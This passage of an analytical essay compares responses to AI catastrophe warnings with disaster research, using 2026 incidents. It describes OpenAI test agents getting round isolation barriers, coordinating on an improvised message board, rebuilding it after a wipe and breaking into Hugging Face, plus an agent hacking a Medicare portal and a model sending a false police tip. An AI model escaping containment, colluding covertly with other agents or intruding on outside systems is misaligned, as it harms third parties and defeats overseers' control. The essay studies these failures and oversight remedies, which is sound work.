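They prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of harm over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, since such measures could concentrate power in a few companies or governments. In 2024 they had argued that estimates of the probability of extinction, such as "10% within ten years", reflect personal worry and are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

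In a later guide to their essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean trivial, and that they expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They also wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups agreed that if sufficiently strong AI arrived and spread that soon, it would not be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption, so fast progress in AI capabilities does not refute it. The break-in is harder to reconcile with it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the incident. But the harm was limited, and people found out and responded, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn.

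The sceptics' argument could justify public calm, but it does not seem to explain it. Most Americans tell pollsters that the danger is real, so the sceptics cannot have convinced many of them.

### Where the comparison with natural hazards fails

AI researchers disagree about whether the hazard exists at all, whereas hydrologists argued about the size of a 1,000-year flood on the Ahr but never doubted that rivers flood. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and co-workers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median chance of about 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave about 0.4%. Neither group changed its estimate much after months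 of argument. When scientists disagree this much, officials cannot follow the usual advice to issue one consistent message with them.

A warning of AI catastrophe within ten years, like a forecast of an earthquake within 30 years, has no specific date, so it gives people little reason to act this week. There is also no safe place to go. Unlike hurricane forecasters, many of the people giving the warnings are building the technology they warn about. That gives them inside knowledge, but the public can reasonably wonder why they continue, or whether the warnings are also meant to advertise how powerful their products are.

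Individuals also have no obvious way to protect themselves. By the arithmetic used earlier for a hurricane, someone who believes they have a 10% chance of dying and values their life at $10 million should pay up to $1 million for a sure escape, but nobody sells one. Suppose, for illustration, that writing to a legislator reduces the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The writer's own expected gain is a thousandth of a cent, which is not worth the time. The expected gain across 8 billion people is $80,000, so the letter is well worth writing for someone who cares about everyone else.

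A person who does nothing may be selfish or doubt that letters work, without underestimating the danger. Using a chatbot is also consistent with worrying about extinction, since one customer's boycott would hardly affect the risk. In a flood, researchers can learn something about what people believe from who leaves. With AI, mostly governments and companies can take the actions that could substantially reduce the danger, so household behaviour is very weak evidence of complacency.

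## How governments and AI companies have responded to warnings

Complacency is also easier to study in governments and AI companies than in households, because institutions leave dated records. Investigators rarely learn exactly when someone first noticed a flood, but logs, alerts and emails exist for several AI incidents of 2026.

A comparison with earlier disasters is evidence where people in these records faced the same decision, such as whether an alarm was real or whom to tell. It is an analogy if the AI case resembles a flood or a bank crash only in outline. Even the evidence comes from small incidents, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

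### Signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from one another and from the internet, but they got around both barriers and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) report that OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

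| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The significance does not reach the people who later lead the security response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff trace it to agents using the board | On-call staff decide the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared service, which fails | The security team repairs it, wiping the board as a side effect; testing resumes |
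| 8 July | Agents rebuild the board and regain internet access | None until 19 July |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity at OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the tests, and link the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the intrusion. The case is evidence about normalcy bias because staff faced the first question in the Protective Action Decision Model, whether there was a real threat. Missing information explains much of the response on 5 July, since the people in charge did not understand what another team had seen. The decision on 27 June looks more like discounting the danger. The test may have made the danger easier to discount, because agents that are supposed to be hacking produce suspicious activity even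 when nothing is wrong.

OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After 2011, Japan's tsunami forecasters similarly began to assume the worst until they had better data.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The evaluation organisation METR sent outside investigators, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent only six days at the company and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. They took no payment. Their report is a good source on what the agents did, but not on why staff missed the signs. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate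 the causes of the most serious ones.

### Whether incidents prompt action

Political scientists call an incident that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or reveals a possible greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they got officials' attention, but that policy change depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Environmental groups, which had no counterpart for hurricanes, pressed for action after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after more than a decade of deadlock.

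The break-in fits most of the definition. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", as Fortune (2026) reported, and later a "warning shot". Birkland's work suggests that it would bring a burst of attention, much of it from groups that already cared about AI, and new laws only where someone had a proposal ready.

OpenAI made the quickest and most expensive changes. It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, moved staff to security and safety, and in late August still had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. The same week, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. In September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, as reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed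 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out" the company.

These officials all used powers they already had, and Congress passed no new law in response, which supports Birkland's view that attention comes more easily than new policy. The non-profit's case relies on a California law that took effect in January, six months before the break-in. The law stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

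People also disagreed about what the incident meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Its writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) described an ordinary security failure, because OpenAI had given supposedly isolated agents a shared service with network access. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted in *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running after warning signs appeared.

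Horatau is probably right that better isolation would have prevented this attack. But the agents' growing abilities also contributed, because a badly designed test had been harmless while the agents in it were too weak to exploit the flaw.

### Late notice in Canberra and Philadelphia

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

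| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From the record to OpenAI's email to the responsible agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Mileti and Sorensen's division of warning delays applies here almost unchanged. OpenAI first detected the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took at least four weeks to tell the agency, and sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026) and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026).

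OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But others could have used the same flaw to get in, and the agency did not know to look for it for 83 days, until the emailed apology arrived.

Nothing in this sequence suggests that OpenAI feared causing panic. The company may have been checking the facts or taking legal advice. It also had a commercial reason to avoid bad news. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to reassure investors and governments before selling shares to the public. Neither this motive nor the dates show which explanation is right. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

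Anthropic disclosed in October that during a July test its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site had marked the tip as spam. The problem was mainly detection. According to the Business Times, police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

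Both cases are evidence that AI companies can be slow to notice what their systems have done and to tell the people affected. The comparison with Armero or L'Aquila is limited, because nobody's life depended on the message in the AI cases.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Officials and companies responded differently to a more serious discovery. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto (2026) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement saying that it and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models,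 and had told the government first.

The table sets the announcements against the five things that, according to research on disaster warnings, a message should contain.

| Element | The December announcements |
|---|---|
| Source | US, British and Australian agencies, backed by eight large technology companies |
| Hazard | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet |
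| Location | No algorithms named |
| Time | No immediate threat to the public; the two AI companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027 |
| Action | Move to the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics |

The strongest part of the warning was its advice to replace old encryption, because organisations could follow it without knowing which algorithm was weak. Experts had already recommended the switch as protection against future quantum computers, so the work would still be useful if the new weaknesses proved minor. Eight companies endorsed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also urged faster adoption.

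The missing location caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The timing added to the confusion. Only days earlier, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic had published research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, a kind of mathematics that some of the new standards use. Readers heard doubts about the new standards and then an urgent call to adopt them. The companies later explained that the two findings were unrelated.

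Leaving the algorithms out made sense because an attacker who knew which method was weak could start work on it at once, whereas a storm cannot use a forecast. But secrecy also makes the companies harder to check. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot measure the delay as they can in the Medicare case.

The deadlines could also encourage people to wait. A presidential order from June requires US agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, and to finish the rest by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their example may persuade other companies more than the order does, but only three days have passed, so it is too early to know how many will follow.

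### Safeguards and confidence

The levee effect may have a counterpart in AI if a company that trusts its safeguards runs more dangerous tests or uses its models more widely. If a safeguard makes each agent 100 times less likely to attack other computers, a company that runs 100 times as many agents can expect as many attacks as before. Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) modelled this kind of trade-off, in which developers use better safety methods partly to build more capable systems, so risk falls by less than it otherwise would. The model shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in practice.

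OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents before the break-in and relied on it. It did not apply the protections its customers' systems have, which it later found could make an agent more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the test. OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during the test. It says the version of this monitoring it used by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

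There is a simpler explanation for this than risk compensation. Testers wanted to know what the models could do without safeguards, and even someone with no confidence in the barrier might have left the protections off by mistake. A better example of risk compensation is that testing resumed after the repair of 5 July, because the repair gave staff a reason to continue while the underlying problem remained. Still, nobody has measured whether companies take more risks after adding safeguards, so the comparison with levees is only an analogy.

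In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader who credits the safeguards for the low risk will therefore be too confident about the next, more capable model. The review is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic became careless.

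### Competition and a record without catastrophe

Banks suffering from disaster myopia lowered their estimates of risk as calm years passed. A formula that lowers the estimate in the same way, applied to the four years since the release of ChatGPT, gives a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe next year, with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below 45%. The 1 in 6 figure should not be taken as a forecast, because it comes almost entirely from the formula's starting assumption. Four years without a catastrophe are very little evidence about the risk, and even less if the systems of 2027 are much more capable than those of 2023.

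At least in public, AI companies have not talked as if the danger were shrinking, as the bankers did. OpenAI rated its Astra model's hacking ability "critical". In August, it and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Competition fits the facts better, since it can lead a company to continue even when it estimates that the risk is high. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, danger can rise with more teams, more hostility between them, or better knowledge of rivals' progress. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they apply to real companies only by analogy. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the bleakest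 version of this explanation, because the company accepted what it called "significant cost and delays". But by 1 September, six weeks after disclosing its part in the break-in, it was announcing that it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities at first limited to trusted testers.

### What the laws would have done

One way to judge the laws is to ask how they would have applied to the incidents of 2026.

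| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Bearing on the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January | Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days |
| California's bar on blaming the AI | In force since January | Helps people who sue after harm |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A voluntary code sets a five-day limit for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches |
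| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Would also pause advanced AI development |
| Australian AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | None yet |
| US–China dialogue | Announced in September | Includes a channel for AI incidents |

California's 15-day limit probably did not apply to the Medicare breach, because the state's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did, but to California's emergency office rather than the Australian government. The European limit is stricter, but it is doubtful how far it covers an internal model never sold in Europe. None of these rules clearly required the simplest remedy, which was for OpenAI to tell the Australian agency quickly.

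Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence addresses the catastrophe itself rather than the incidents. They introduced it in September, after the break-in and amid that month's resignations and warnings, so the break-in may have helped put it on the agenda but was not the only cause. In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details. The incident channel could matter more than the summit language if officials on both sides respond to messages faster than those sent to the Medicare inbox were answered.

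### Too weak, or proportionate

Critics who think the response is too weak can point to six weeks of missed signs, 83 days of silence towards Australia, and the lack of any law from Congress on catastrophic risk. Others can argue that it is proportionate because the known incidents injured nobody, courts and regulators are already using existing law, and researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ at least tenfold.

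The two sides are partly judging different measures. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A pause that costs $500 billion a year would have to cut it by 5 percentage points. These figures are invented, and counting human extinction would make the loss far larger, but the ratio between the two thresholds depends only on what the measures cost. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely should still want prompt reporting, independent investigators and monitoring of every risky test. The response so far looks too weak on these cheap measures. The incidents are weak evidence for or against a ban or a long pause, because they show that agents can escape a poorly built test but not how likely such an escape is to end in catastrophe.

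Future records could help to separate the two readings:

- **Reporting times.** If companies take response seriously, the gap between finding an incident and telling the victim should fall from weeks to days.
- **Repeated causes.** A new break-in through an unmonitored test would suggest that the lessons of July did not last. A new kind of failure would be weaker evidence of complacency.
- **Commitments made in advance.** A company can announce which test result would stop a release. Whether it then stops, with a rival about to launch, will reveal more than another statement of concern.
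- **Outside checks.** If independent investigators keep finding higher risks than the companies reported, the companies' estimates are too low.

A year without a reported incident could mean that the safeguards worked, that the danger was small, or that nobody looked. Outside investigators could tell which explanation was right if they had access to complete logs of near misses.
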